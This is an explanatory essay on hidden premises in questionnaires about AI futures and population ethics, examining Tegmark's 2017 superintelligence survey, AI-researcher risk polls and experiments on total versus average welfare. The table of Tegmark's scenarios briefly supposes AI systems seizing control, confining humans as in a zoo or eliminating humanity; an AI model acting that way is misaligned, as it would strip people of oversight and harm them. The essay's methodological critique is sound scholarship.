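# Hidden premises in questionnaires about AI futures

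## What the questionnaires ask and what makes a premise hidden

In questionnaires about AI futures, people state what kind of future with advanced artificial intelligence they expect, fear or would prefer. The respondents are usually members of the public or AI researchers, though researchers now also put similar questions to language models. For a typical item, the respondent reads a short scenario or a list of options and gives one answer. Concluding from these answers that "most people want X", or that they value it, requires further claims. Some of those claims never appear in the questionnaire, and these are its hidden premises.

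Researchers, campaigners and AI developers all use such surveys. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed the field using a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies. They give three purposes for the surveys: understanding people's attitudes and behavior, monitoring AI's effects on society, and giving people affected by AI a voice in how it is built and governed. They add that the answers can help developers decide how a model should behave, and they warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, announced an initiative against superintelligence and cited in the headline a poll showing that Americans do not want it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked 81,000 people an open question about their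 hopes for AI, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. The organizer of a smaller project, in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Call for submissions choice of futures survey questions*, argued that if the public does not state its preferences, it gives up its say to corporations, wealthy interest groups and technocrats.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2017 survey

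In August 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an organization that works to steer AI away from extreme large-scale risks, posted a survey on its website to accompany *Life 3.0*, a book by the institute's co-founder, the cosmologist Max Tegmark. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the answers of the first 14,866 people and invites readers to add their own. The sample is therefore self-selected, made up of people who found the page and cared enough to fill in a form. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) credits the survey with drawing "over 50,000 people", but that figure appears among counts of website readers, so it is probably the number of visitors rather than completed surveys.

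Other surveys do better on sampling. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, for instance, gives the exact text that respondents saw, next to percentages weighted to represent the US adult population. With a better sample, we know more about whose views the answers represent, but no more about what the answers mean. Even a perfectly representative survey can rest on the same hidden premises as a web poll.

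Tegmark first asks when, if ever, AI will outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, and whether that will be a good thing. He then asks whether the respondent wants superintelligence, which he defines as general intelligence far beyond human level. He introduces this question by saying that everything we love about civilization "arguably" comes from intelligence, and infers that we could do even better by adding machine intelligence to our own. He also mentions the worry that the machines would end up controlling us, with goals that may not match ours. Further questions ask who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, whether the respondent would want an AI helper to be conscious, what a future civilization should strive for, and whether life should spread into the cosmos, which depends partly on whether unused matter and energy count as wasted.

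Last comes a choice among 12 scenarios for the coming millennia, which Tegmark works out in the book. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarized them in a line or two each, roughly as follows. ("Uploads" are human minds running on computers.)

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live together in peace, thanks to property rights |
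| Benevolent Dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live together in peace, thanks to the abolition of property and a guaranteed income |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence does little except prevent a second one, and technological progress stalls for good |
| Protector God | A nearly all-powerful AI maximizes human happiness while people keep the feeling of being in control; many doubt that it exists |
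| Enslaved God | Humans confine a superintelligence and use its technology and wealth, for good or ill |
| Conquerors | An AI takes control and gets rid of humanity |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who get a graceful exit and regard the AIs as worthy offspring |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals |
| 1984 | A human-led surveillance state permanently bans certain AI research |
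| Reversion | Humanity returns to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish |
| Self-destruction | Humanity drives itself extinct by other means before superintelligence exists |

Each scenario specifies how power is arranged and what happens to technology, and often how the inhabitants feel about their situation. People mostly approve of the Benevolent Dictator, for example, while the Zookeeper's humans lament their fate. Respondents who choose a scenario cannot accept only some of its parts.

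### A test for hidden premises

A hidden premise is a claim that an analyst needs in order to get from an answer to the reported conclusion, and that nobody either stated to the respondent or asked the respondent about. Written out, the inference looks like this:

1. The respondent gave answer A.
2. Premise P is true.
3. Therefore conclusion C is true of the respondent.

One can test for a hidden premise by looking for two people who would both give answer A but disagree about P, such that C is true of only one of them. If such a pair is easy to find, answer A does not support C by itself. The pair must differ on C because people who pick the same scenario will disagree about many things, most of which make no difference to what an analyst wants to report.

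An imaginary pair is enough to show that the inference depends on P. It doesn't show how many actual respondents resemble each of the two, which a researcher can usually find out only by asking them more questions.

Tegmark's question, whether the respondent wants superintelligent AI, includes no terms and no date. Two people could both answer yes even though one wants companies to build it as soon as they can, while the other wants it only once researchers have shown that people can control it and would vote to stop work on it until then. A headline saying that both support the development of superintelligence today would be right only about the first. Its hidden premise is that someone who wants a thing to exist also wants it on the terms on which it is likely to arrive.

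This matters in practice because the cautious position is popular. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a national survey of 2,000 US adults in which a majority did not support developing human-level AI until developers can prove it safe and controllable. Someone with that view could reasonably answer Tegmark's question either way.

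Two people might both pick Egalitarian Utopia as the best of the 12 scenarios. One wants to abolish property. The other has no strong feelings about property but does not want superintelligent machines around, and has noticed that Conn lists superintelligences among the inhabitants of the Libertarian Utopia but not the egalitarian one. An analyst who reports that respondents would rather abolish property than protect it is right only about the first person. The premise here is that anyone who chooses a scenario endorses the particular feature that interests the analyst.

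The narrower conclusion that a certain share of respondents chose Egalitarian Utopia from this list needs no such premise. An analyst can always narrow a conclusion until it needs none, but readers then learn little about what people value, which is what the survey was meant to find out.

### Where premises sit

Premises can enter through a question's wording, its answer options, its stipulations (conditions the respondent has to assume), and the analysis of the answers.

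A premise in a question's wording is usually a presupposition, a claim taken as true whichever answer the respondent gives. Linguists identify presuppositions by negating a sentence and checking what it still implies. "Ana has stopped smoking" implies that Ana used to smoke, and "Ana has not stopped smoking" ordinarily implies it too. A yes-or-no question carries the same presupposition, so if Ana never smoked, neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to "Has Ana stopped smoking?"

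Tegmark's question about the AI helper works the same way. "I want my AI helper to be conscious" and "I do not want my AI helper to be conscious" both suggest that the helper could be conscious. A respondent who is certain that no machine could ever have experiences will probably answer no, and so will one who thinks machine consciousness is quite possible but dreads it, perhaps because a conscious helper could suffer. If an analyst reports that both would prefer an unconscious helper to a conscious one, the report is accurate only for the worried respondent, because the other thinks conscious machines are impossible and hasn't compared the two. An extra answer option ("I don't think this is possible") would cancel the presupposition, so it makes sense to read the wording and the options together.

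Answer options can also contain premises about which views people hold. *Survey Results* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, includes a question about creating new sentient beings. Readers could call it exactly comparable to improving existing lives, good but less good than that, morally neutral, or bad. The only other option was "I am not a consequentialist or otherwise don't want to answer this question". Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes. A devout person who rejects consequentialism and considers every new life a great good would therefore have to choose the same option as someone who didn't want to answer. Counting that option as abstention assumes that only consequentialists have a view on the question. There is also no option for people who think that creating a new being is better than improving existing lives by the same amount.

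Stipulations are a slightly odd case because the respondent reads the condition, such as "Assume there is no overpopulation." The hidden premise is that the respondent accepted it. *The long term future an attitude survey*, a post with discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that many of the people who preferred the smaller of two civilizations were unwilling to accept the stipulations. If they were picturing a crowded planet despite the instructions, their answers are evidence about crowding and hardly bear on whether more people make a future better.

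The analysis can bring in a premise even when the question is open-ended. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% wrote about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. More wrote about malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). From these answers, they infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence.

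That inference depends on the premise that anyone who doesn't name a danger first doesn't take it seriously. Suppose two researchers both write "misinformation". One is sure that AI will never threaten human survival. The other puts the chance at one in twenty, but worries more about misinformation because it is already here. The inference holds only for the first researcher, and the second is plausible. AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers repeatedly since 2016, asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Half of the respondents put it at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A researcher can be in that half without being among the 3%.

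### Leading questions and ambiguous questions

A leading question pushes respondents towards a particular answer, and the objection to it is that the same people would have answered differently if the wording had been neutral. A question with a hidden premise may not favour any answer, and the objection is then to how the analyst interprets the responses.

It is fair to criticize the preamble to Tegmark's superintelligence question as leading. He praises intelligence first and mentions the worry second, and it is hard to tell without testing whether the two cancel out. A split-ballot experiment, in which random groups of respondents get different wordings, could settle that. But his claim that intelligence produced everything we love about civilization, though contestable, is not a hidden premise, because it is stated openly and a respondent who disagrees can see it and discount it.

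Critics of the AI Impacts poll have complained about both leading questions and hidden premises. Scientific American carried an objection to the framing of the extinction question, under a headline to the effect that the survey exaggerates the risk. This is a complaint about a leading question, which neutral wording would answer. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the poll treated AI researchers as having privileged access to the knowledge such forecasts require. That is a complaint about a hidden premise, which would remain even with neutral wording, because a researcher can write down "5%" without believing that the number rests on any expertise.

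Two people who give the same answer to an ambiguous question may be answering different questions. A commenter on *The long term future an attitude survey* pointed to a sentence about the two civilizations, "Their members are equally happy." This could mean only that both populations have the same level of welfare, whatever that level is, or it could also mean that the level is a good one. Respondents who read the sentence differently have not yet disagreed about anything, and a clearer sentence would remove the problem. Clearer sentences do not remove hidden premises in general, because two people can understand a question perfectly, and in the same way, and still disagree about the claim the analyst relies on. But ambiguity can lead to a hidden premise if the analyst overlooks it and assumes that everyone was picturing good lives.

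### Some ethical vocabulary

Many premises in questions about the far future are ethical and can be stated exactly using a few terms from moral philosophy.

An *outcome* is everything that happens in the world if someone makes a given choice. For choices about AI, this may include events centuries from now. *Welfare* is how well a life goes for whoever is living it. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of (pleasure and the absence of suffering, satisfied preferences, or a longer list of goods), but most questions in these surveys can be stated without settling that.

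*Consequentialism* is the view that only outcomes decide whether an act is right. People who believe in rights typically reject it, because they hold that some ways of treating a person are wrong even when the outcome is better overall. *Aggregative* consequentialists also evaluate outcomes by adding up gains and losses across individuals. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) gives the example of classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and suffering. They may consider a future with 10^20 happy people exactly as good as a future with 10^20 miserable people is bad. They might therefore accept astronomical numbers of suffering individuals if there were no other way to create even larger numbers of happy ones.

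If a population's size can change, it matters whether we look at total or average welfare. Suppose a population has n members with welfare levels w₁, …, wₙ. On the *total view*, a population is better if the sum w₁ + … + wₙ is larger, and on the *average view*, it is better if that sum divided by n is larger.

A small example shows how far apart these are. Ten people have a welfare of 60 each, so the total is 600 and the average is 60. Now there are two ways to add 38 units:

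| Change | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Spread 38 units among the ten existing people | 638 | 63.8 |
| Create an eleventh person with a welfare of 38 | 638 | 58 |

On the total view, the two changes are equally good. This is the first option in the Slate Star Codex question, that creating a life with 100 units of welfare is exactly as good as improving existing lives by 100 units. On the average view, the first change makes things better and the second makes them worse, even though the new person has a life worth living and nobody else loses anything.

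The average and total views also treat the sentence "Their members are equally happy" differently. If one civilization has 1 billion people and another has 10 billion at the same level of welfare, neither is better on the average view. On the total view, the larger one is ten times as good if that level is above zero and ten times as bad if it is below, so a follower of the total view needs an answer to the commenter's query about that sentence to know which civilization to pick.

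Many people hold neither view. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we want existing people to be happy but are "neutral about making happy people". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) treats this line as the statement of a common intuition. Someone who agrees with Narveson can still choose the civilization of 10 billion, perhaps for the music it would produce or because a larger population seems less likely to die out. Counting that choice as support for the total view assumes that the respondent reached it by adding up welfare across lives, and whether people do that is an empirical question.

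## The premise that a future's value is a sum over lives

Suppose a survey finds that most people prefer a galaxy full of happy people to a single happy planet. An analyst who concludes that they think value adds up across lives is assuming that they reached their answers by adding. They may not have, and even those who did may have added something other than happiness, or given some happiness more weight than the rest.

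### Six claims in one theory

Classical utilitarianism, the best-known form of aggregative consequentialism, combines at least six claims. People can hold some of them without the others.

| Claim | Someone who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Only outcomes decide whether an act is right | A believer in rights, who would not torture one person to cheer up a million |
| Only welfare makes an outcome better or worse | A perfectionist, who values knowledge, art or achievement for its own sake |
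| Everyone's welfare counts equally | A partialist, who gives extra weight to family, compatriots or humans |
| Gains and losses add up across people | An anti-aggregationist, who thinks no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death |
| People who may never exist count too | Narveson, who is neutral about making happy people |
| Happiness and suffering of equal size cancel out | A negative utilitarian, who gives suffering more weight than happiness, or gives happiness none |

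The total view in its usual form needs all of these except the first, since it ranks populations and not acts. Some rival views are closer to plain addition than anti-aggregationism is. Followers of the average view add up welfare and then divide by the number of people. Prioritarians also add, but they give more weight to a unit of welfare if it goes to someone who is badly off.

The total and average views disagree most uncomfortably when lives are bad. Suppose 1,000 people are in agony, each with a welfare of −100, and another 1,000 are added at −90. The total falls from −100,000 to −190,000, but the average rises from −100 to −95. So on the average view, creating a thousand people in near-maximal agony improves the world. Most moral philosophers reject the average view because of such cases. The total view also has an awkward implication, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant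 Conclusion: for any population of perfectly happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better.

### A hundred trillion trillion miserable beings

The Slate Star Codex post *Survey Results*, which covers a survey of 1,090 respondents, includes a version of Parfit's comparison. It compares a world of 100 trillion trillion sentient beings, all miserable, "but not quite so miserable that they wish they were never born", with a world of 1 million happy beings who consider their world a utopia.

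Suppose a life in the utopia has a welfare of 100, for a total of 10⁸. The large world has 10²⁶ inhabitants, so on the total view it is better if each has a welfare above 10⁻¹⁸. If their welfare is even slightly below zero, the large world is catastrophically worse. The comparison therefore depends on whether a miserable life is above or below zero, which the wording doesn't specify. Not wishing you had never been born is an attitude, and someone whose life contains far more bad than good might hold it because they love their children. Several people complained to the blogger that they couldn't make sense of a being who is generally unhappy but does not wish it had never been born.

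A second difficulty is that the instructions told respondents to ignore effects on other people and choose whatever would make them selfishly happier, but the respondent doesn't appear in either world. A natural way to comply is to ask which world one would rather live in, and then even a convinced follower of the total view would pick the utopia.

To count a vote for the small world as a vote against adding up welfare, an analyst has to assume that the respondent

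- compared the worlds, and did not just pick the nicer one to live in;
- thought that the miserable lives were worth living on balance;
- did not weigh the suffering in those lives more heavily than the happiness;
- gave the utopia no credit for anything beyond its inhabitants' welfare, such as its art or its justice;
- gave every sentient being equal weight, even if the large world brought mice to mind.

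A vote for the large world is less ambiguous but still not decisive, because someone might choose it believing that so many minds would eventually find a way out of their misery.

People who reject the whole comparison had no way to say so. One reader left the question blank because, unlike the survey's question about heaven and hell, it did not let respondents refuse. Still, the answers are probably not pure noise. They correlated with answers to the survey's direct question about whether creating new beings is good, and answers to that question correlated with nothing else in the survey. At least some respondents must have ignored the instruction to be selfish and treated the question as one about ethics.

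### How much happiness makes up for suffering

In *Population ethical intuitions* (2021), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues studied such judgments much more carefully, in nine experiments with 5,776 participants recruited online in the United States. In the first, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some were extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest were extremely unhappy, with experiences like being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world exists than that it doesn't. The mean answer was about 76%. Other participants imagined that everyone experienced both states and said what percentage of the time people would have to be happy. Their mean answer was 75%.

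It is tempting to conclude that people give suffering three times the weight of happiness. To see what that takes, let p be the share of happy people, h the intensity of their happiness and s the intensity of the others' suffering. If someone gives suffering λ times the weight of equally intense happiness, the world breaks even when

p · h = λ · (1 − p) · s, so λ = (p / (1 − p)) · (h / s).

With p = 0.75, λ is 3 only if falling in love is exactly as intense as being tortured. Someone who thinks torture is three times as intense, and who simply adds up happiness and suffering, would also answer 75%, but their λ would be 1. The result therefore depends on assuming that the two experiences are equally intense, which few people would accept once they noticed the assumption. Caviola and colleagues raise this problem themselves.

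Their second experiment introduced a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with +1 and −1 as very mild happiness and unhappiness. Each participant judged a world with one of four combinations. The last column below shows the answer someone would have given by simply adding units on this scale.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Mean share of happy people required | Share required by plain addition |
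|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | just over 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | about 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | about 1% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | just over 50% |

Participants' answers moved in the direction that addition predicts, but by much less. Reading "mildly" as 10 instead of 1 barely narrows the gap, since plain addition would then require 91% in the second row and 9% in the third. The third row is the most surprising. Someone who adds up welfare would accept a world in which one person in ten is in bliss and the rest are slightly below neutral, yet participants on average required a clear majority to be in bliss. Perhaps many participants judged by the number of happy people, on the principle that most people in a good world should be happy.

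In a third experiment, the researchers stipulated that the happiness and the suffering were both mild and equally intense, so that an hour of each would feel neutral overall to the people concerned. On average, participants required 62% of people to be happy, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.6. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. So more than a third gave suffering little or no extra weight when the intensities were equal.

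Even the remaining gap may come from how the question was asked. Reinstein summarizes two reviews of the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. In one of them, Stijn Bruers suggests also asking what percentage of unhappy people would make the world negative overall. If the answer were also 62%, people would regard worlds with between 38% and 62% happy people as neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and would be treating happiness and suffering alike. Caviola and colleagues asked only about the upper end of this range, so they can't tell whether people give suffering more weight or are indifferent to a wide range of worlds.

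Before the main experiments, Caviola and colleagues ran a pilot with 172 people. They asked how many generally happy people a new world would need to contain for participants to push a button creating it, if it would also contain 10 people who generally suffer. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each one who suffers, which makes about 99% of the population happy. The first experiment had found a share of about 75%, even though it compared love with torture.

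The format may explain part of the gap, because a percentage can't go above 100 and a free number has no upper limit. But the pilot also asked about an act. Someone can believe it would be good for a world with 1,000 happy people and 10 miserable ones to exist, and still refuse to create the 10 themselves. Treating the button as a measure of how good the world is requires the first claim in the table, that only outcomes matter, which many people reject. Caviola and colleagues also found higher requirements when they asked about actions, though they say framing may account for some of the difference.

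The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* uses the pilot to argue that the public cares most about avoiding terrible futures. It adds that about a third of respondents to Tegmark's 2017 survey ranked minimizing suffering as the top aim for a future civilization, and that around 45% of the 99 people in another survey would not accept a minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years. The conclusion may well be true, but someone can rank minimizing suffering first because there is so much of it to remove, while giving a unit of suffering the same weight as a unit of happiness. The question about extra years concerns one's own life, so the answers don't show whether or how respondents would add happiness and suffering across people.

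### Whether creating happy people is good

The fifth claim in the table is that possible people count. Narveson's followers deny this for people whose lives would be happy, and many of them also hold the Asymmetry, the view that a child's foreseeable misery is a reason not to have the child but foreseeable happiness is no reason to have one.

Most participants in the experiments by Caviola and colleagues don't seem to treat a future's value as a sum over lives. They rated changes to a world of a million neutral people on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 as neutral. The mean rating was 5.1 for adding one extremely happy person and 3.1 for adding one extremely unhappy person. Those ratings are almost equally far from the midpoint, which is odd because participants in the earlier experiments weighted suffering more heavily. In a follow-up, the rating for adding a happy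 person was 5.6 when the world was empty and 4.7 when it held 10 billion neutral people.

These ratings are evidence against neutrality about happy lives, but they cannot favor totals over averages, because adding an extremely happy person to a neutral world raises both. The difference between the ratings for the empty and full worlds fits averages slightly better, because the newcomer adds 100 units to either total but barely changes the average of 10 billion people. One more person may also just seem a smaller change in a crowd.

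In *Making people happy or making happy people?* (2017), the economist Dean Spears found that many participants, though not all, said a larger population living good lives could be better, and that their answers varied with how the question was put. According to the summary by Caviola and colleagues, participants in one of these studies ranked populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people. When all the lives were excellent, 46% ranked the larger population higher, but only 35% did when the lives were merely good. When the lives were bad, 69% ranked the smaller population higher. Someone who held the total view would be in all three groups, so at most 35% can have answered consistently with it. Only 12% were indifferent to size, as the average view requires. Many of the others may have worried about overpopulation, which some mentioned in their comments.

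Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, used a more familiar setting, in which a happy couple with two children is deciding whether to conceive a third. Respondents read possible facts about the child, for example that the child would be good at sports, and classified each as a moral reason for having the child, a reason against, or irrelevant. Nearly three-quarters said both that an especially happy life would count in favor and that an especially miserable one would count against. Only 12.5% in the first version of the study and 15.1% in the second gave answers that fit the Asymmetry.

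Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that respondents may have had other reasons for their answers. A joyful child would be good company for the parents and siblings. The couple is undecided, presumably because they have worries, and learning that the child will be happy removes some of them. Happiness might also offset the pains that any life contains without being a reason to create that life. And some respondents may have had religious reasons for welcoming children. With only three options, people with any of these reasons would answer "counts in favor", even if they accept the Asymmetry.

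Spears had anticipated the point about benefits to others. In a later experiment, he told some respondents that everyone except the child would be equally well off either way, and this made no difference to their answers. Aaron replies that Spears didn't tell them that the *parents* knew this. That seems to me a bit strained as an account of how people read surveys, but another of Aaron's observations is harder to dismiss.

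In those later experiments, respondents judged lives of varying quality on a scale from 0 to 10. Even for the best possible life, no more than about 47% said its quality counted in favor of having the child. If three-quarters of people believed that happiness is a reason to create someone, a different wording should not lower the figure that far.

Spears answered in *Reply to Aaron* that the Asymmetry conflicts with several combinations of other well-supported principles, such as rationality and rejecting the idea that any extra life makes things worse. That is a reason to doubt the Asymmetry, but it doesn't show what the respondents meant. The empty-world experiment by Caviola and colleagues is more helpful because an empty world has no parents or siblings who could benefit. Together, the studies suggest that strict neutrality is a minority view. They don't show that most people hold the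 total view, and Spears doesn't claim that they do. His label "utilitarian" for the majority answer also covers prioritarians and followers of the average view.

### Totals against averages

To separate the two views, Caviola and colleagues first held either total or average happiness fixed. When two civilizations had the same total happiness, with 4,000 people at +60 or 6,000 at +40, participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier one. When everyone was equally happy, they preferred a civilization of 10,000 people to one of 1,000, but slightly preferred one of 1 billion to one of 10 billion.

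Another experiment tested how people weigh totals against averages. Civilization A always had 1,000 people at +100, for a total of 100,000. Participants compared it with five larger civilizations on a scale from 1 (definitely A) to 7 (definitely the larger one). The researchers told half of them to go with their gut and half to think carefully.

| Larger civilization | Its total | Mean answer, gut reaction | Mean answer, reflection |
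|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 9 million | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 7 million | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 5 million | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 50 million | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 50 billion | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Participants accepted a small drop in the average in exchange for many more people, but not a large drop. The total grows by a factor of 10,000 between the third row and the last, yet the answers hardly change. Reflection shifted the answers towards totals in every row, but in the last three rows the mean answer still favored the smaller civilization.

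The effect of reflection may come from the way the researchers presented the numbers. Participants could compare averages just by looking at two numbers on the screen, but they had to multiply to compare totals, and people who think for longer are more likely to do the multiplication. Caviola and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that intuition always favors averages.

They also suggest that people may replace the hard question with an easier one, namely how good it would be to live a life like that. Someone who does this will ignore population size and so will seem to hold the average view. But they have no view about averages, and would presumably be horrified by the case of the thousand people at −90.

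The last of the nine experiments tested that case. Participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with a civilization that had the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90, −50 or −10. On average, they preferred the larger civilization. Yet when the researchers then asked in general terms whether it is good or bad for such unhappy people to come into existence, participants said it was bad. About 35% of those who considered unhappy populations sided with totals on the general question and with averages on the concrete comparisons. An analyst who had asked only one of the two questions would have confidently reported the opposite of what the other question showed.

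### Insensitivity to numbers

In a well-known 1992 study, which Caviola and colleagues cite, William Desvousges and colleagues found that people would pay roughly the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity and usually regard it as a mistake. They argue that if saving one bird is worth something, saving a hundred times as many must be worth much more.

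That conclusion needs a premise about the respondents. The effect appears when people consider one number at a time, so someone who hears about 2,000 birds need not have any opinion about 200,000, let alone think the two are worth the same. Respondents may also have been stating what they could afford, or what they considered a decent contribution to a good cause. Some may think that protecting wildlife is a duty that doesn't grow in proportion to the number of animals.

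Other findings do look like mistakes. In an experiment by Daniel Bartels, also cited by Caviola and colleagues, people preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. It is hard to think of a principle that would justify saving five fewer people because they belong to a smaller group. The preference also weakened when people reflected.

A reasonable test is to show people what addition implies and see whether they stand by their answers. If a respondent sees all three numbers of birds and asks to change the amount, the original answer was a mistake by their own standards. A respondent who declines to change it is refusing to add, and an analyst who "corrects" the answer is replacing that person's ethics with a different one.

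The population experiments contain signs of both confusion and a considered rejection of totals. Only 35% of participants in the happy condition could work out that 4,000 people at +60 have a total happiness of 240,000, and about as many thought the total was 60. This looks like confusion, and an analyst should hesitate to conclude that people have considered and rejected totals if they don't know what a total is. But the participants who got all the arithmetic right showed the same preference for the higher average, so confusion can't be the whole explanation. Participants also responded to size, moving towards the smaller option as the civilizations grew from thousands to billions, whether the inhabitants were happy, neutral or unhappy.

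The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) interprets the data as evidence that ordinary people resist a purely arithmetic approach. The anonymous evaluator also objects to the arithmetic because people adapt to their circumstances. Someone at +100 will drift down and someone at −50 will drift up, so it is unclear what a sum of such passing states measures. But in the passages that Reinstein quotes, the evaluator also wonders whether participants answered at random after being forced into a utilitarian framework. Random answers would not be evidence of resistance. However, the answers in the table above shifted systematically with the happiness levels, which random answers would not do, so the charge of randomness is probably too strong.

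The evaluator's complaint about selection is better. Several experiments counted answers only from participants who accepted the happiness scale and the other assumptions. This ensured that the remaining people were answering the intended question, but it also removed some of those who reject the framework, perhaps for good reasons. In one of the experiments on adding a person, participants could say that the question made no sense to them or that they didn't know, and fewer than 2% did. That is reassuring, but neither option fits people who understand the question and think that one world is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the other.

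### Happiness, welfare and the worst-off

Caviola and colleagues varied only happiness and suffering, and they acknowledge that people value other things. Their example is Van Gogh, who may have suffered more than he enjoyed but whose life many would call worth living because of what he achieved. If achievement is part of how well a life goes, Van Gogh's welfare was higher than his happiness, and the false premise is that a happiness scale measures welfare. But achievement may instead be valuable apart from his welfare, in which case the second claim in the table is false. A respondent's ratings of worlds with and without Van Gogh would not show which of these views the respondent holds.

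There is direct evidence that people want more than happiness, at least for themselves. In *Would You Choose to be Happy?*, Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2015) surveyed nearly 13,000 people in the UK and the US and found them willing to trade happiness against income, health, family, career success and education. On average, they preferred happiness to everything on the list except health. Caviola and colleagues also found signs that people value more than happiness. They asked participants for the ideal size of a civilization in which everyone is unhappy, and the median answer was 100 people. If only welfare mattered, the answer would be zero. The researchers speculate that people value humanity's continued existence for its own sake.

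The most recent large study, Layard and Oparina's *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), examines how much it matters who gets the welfare. It surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 UK adults in August 2025, asking how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on where the person starts. The survey fixed the step from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents rated the higher steps from 0 to 100. The median rating was 83 for the step from 3 to 4 and fell to 49 for the step from 9 to 10. So in the typical answer, a point for the least satisfied counted about twice as much as a point for the most satisfied.

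To summarize the ratings, they used a standard formula for the value S of a society in which person i has life satisfaction Uᵢ (k is a constant that sets the units):

S = (k / (1 − α)) · Σ Uᵢ^(1−α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

An extra point for someone at level U then has a value proportional to U^(−α). If α is 0, every point counts the same and S is a plain sum, as the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham proposed. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters, a view the paper associates with the philosopher John Rawls. The paper's estimate of α was 0.48, which makes S roughly the sum of the square roots of people's satisfaction. Weighting can change which option ranks higher. Moving 1,500 people from 8 to 9 beats moving 1,000 people from 2 to 3 if you add points, but with the median weights the first option scores 75,000 and the second 100,000.

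Respondents who said the question made no sense at all (21%) had an estimated α of −0.10, close to Bentham's value of zero, while those who said it made complete sense had an estimated α of 0.61. The first group tended to give every step the same rating. A committed utilitarian would do that, but so would someone who had given up on the question, and the ratings don't show which. A different method can also give very different numbers. Layard and Oparina compare their result with a 2026 study by Crispin Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 12 in the gambles, depending on how one combines the answers, and more than 50 in the direct ratings.

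Even a perfect estimate of α would not test the fourth claim. Respondents rated improvements for one person at a time, and the researchers then multiplied the ratings by 1,000 and 1,500 people. A respondent who thinks that no number of small gains for contented people can outweigh relief for miserable people had no opportunity to object. The survey also asked only about people who already exist. On population size, Reinstein looked for follow-ups to the nine experiments and found none, though Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, had developed a related experiment in which participants allocate resources.

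### Averaging answers is a different sum

The total view adds up the welfare of a world's inhabitants, whereas researchers who average survey answers combine the opinions of their respondents. Someone can accept either kind of aggregation and reject the other, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

Suppose 100 people compare a small, very happy civilization with a large, fairly happy one. Fifty firmly hold the average view and answer 1, while the other fifty firmly hold the total view and answer 7. The mean is 4, the point labeled "equally good". Reporting that people are indifferent, or that they balance totals against averages, would be wrong about all 100.

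The anonymous evaluator points out that an average of differing moral positions need not be any actual person's view. That may be true of the row comparing a civilization of 100,000 people at +70 with one of 1,000 people at +100. Caviola and colleagues say that participants were, on average, roughly indifferent between the two. The mean after reflection was 4.2, but the standard deviation was 2.17, which is higher than the 2.0 that would result if people had spread themselves evenly over all seven answers. Many participants must therefore have been near the ends of the scale.

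The participants probably don't split into camps as cleanly as in the invented example. If half of them had firmly held the total view, almost all of that half would have chosen the billion people at +50, and the mean for that choice would not have stayed below the midpoint. The researchers may well be right that most people give weight to both considerations, but the means alone can't establish it.

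Survey results can also depend on whether researchers average percentages before or after converting them to ratios. Suppose one person requires 50% happy people and another requires 99%. The mean is 74.5%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. If the researcher converts the answers first, they become 1 to 1 and 99 to 1, with a mean of 50 to 1. The same two opinions can therefore be reported as a mild or an extreme concern with suffering.

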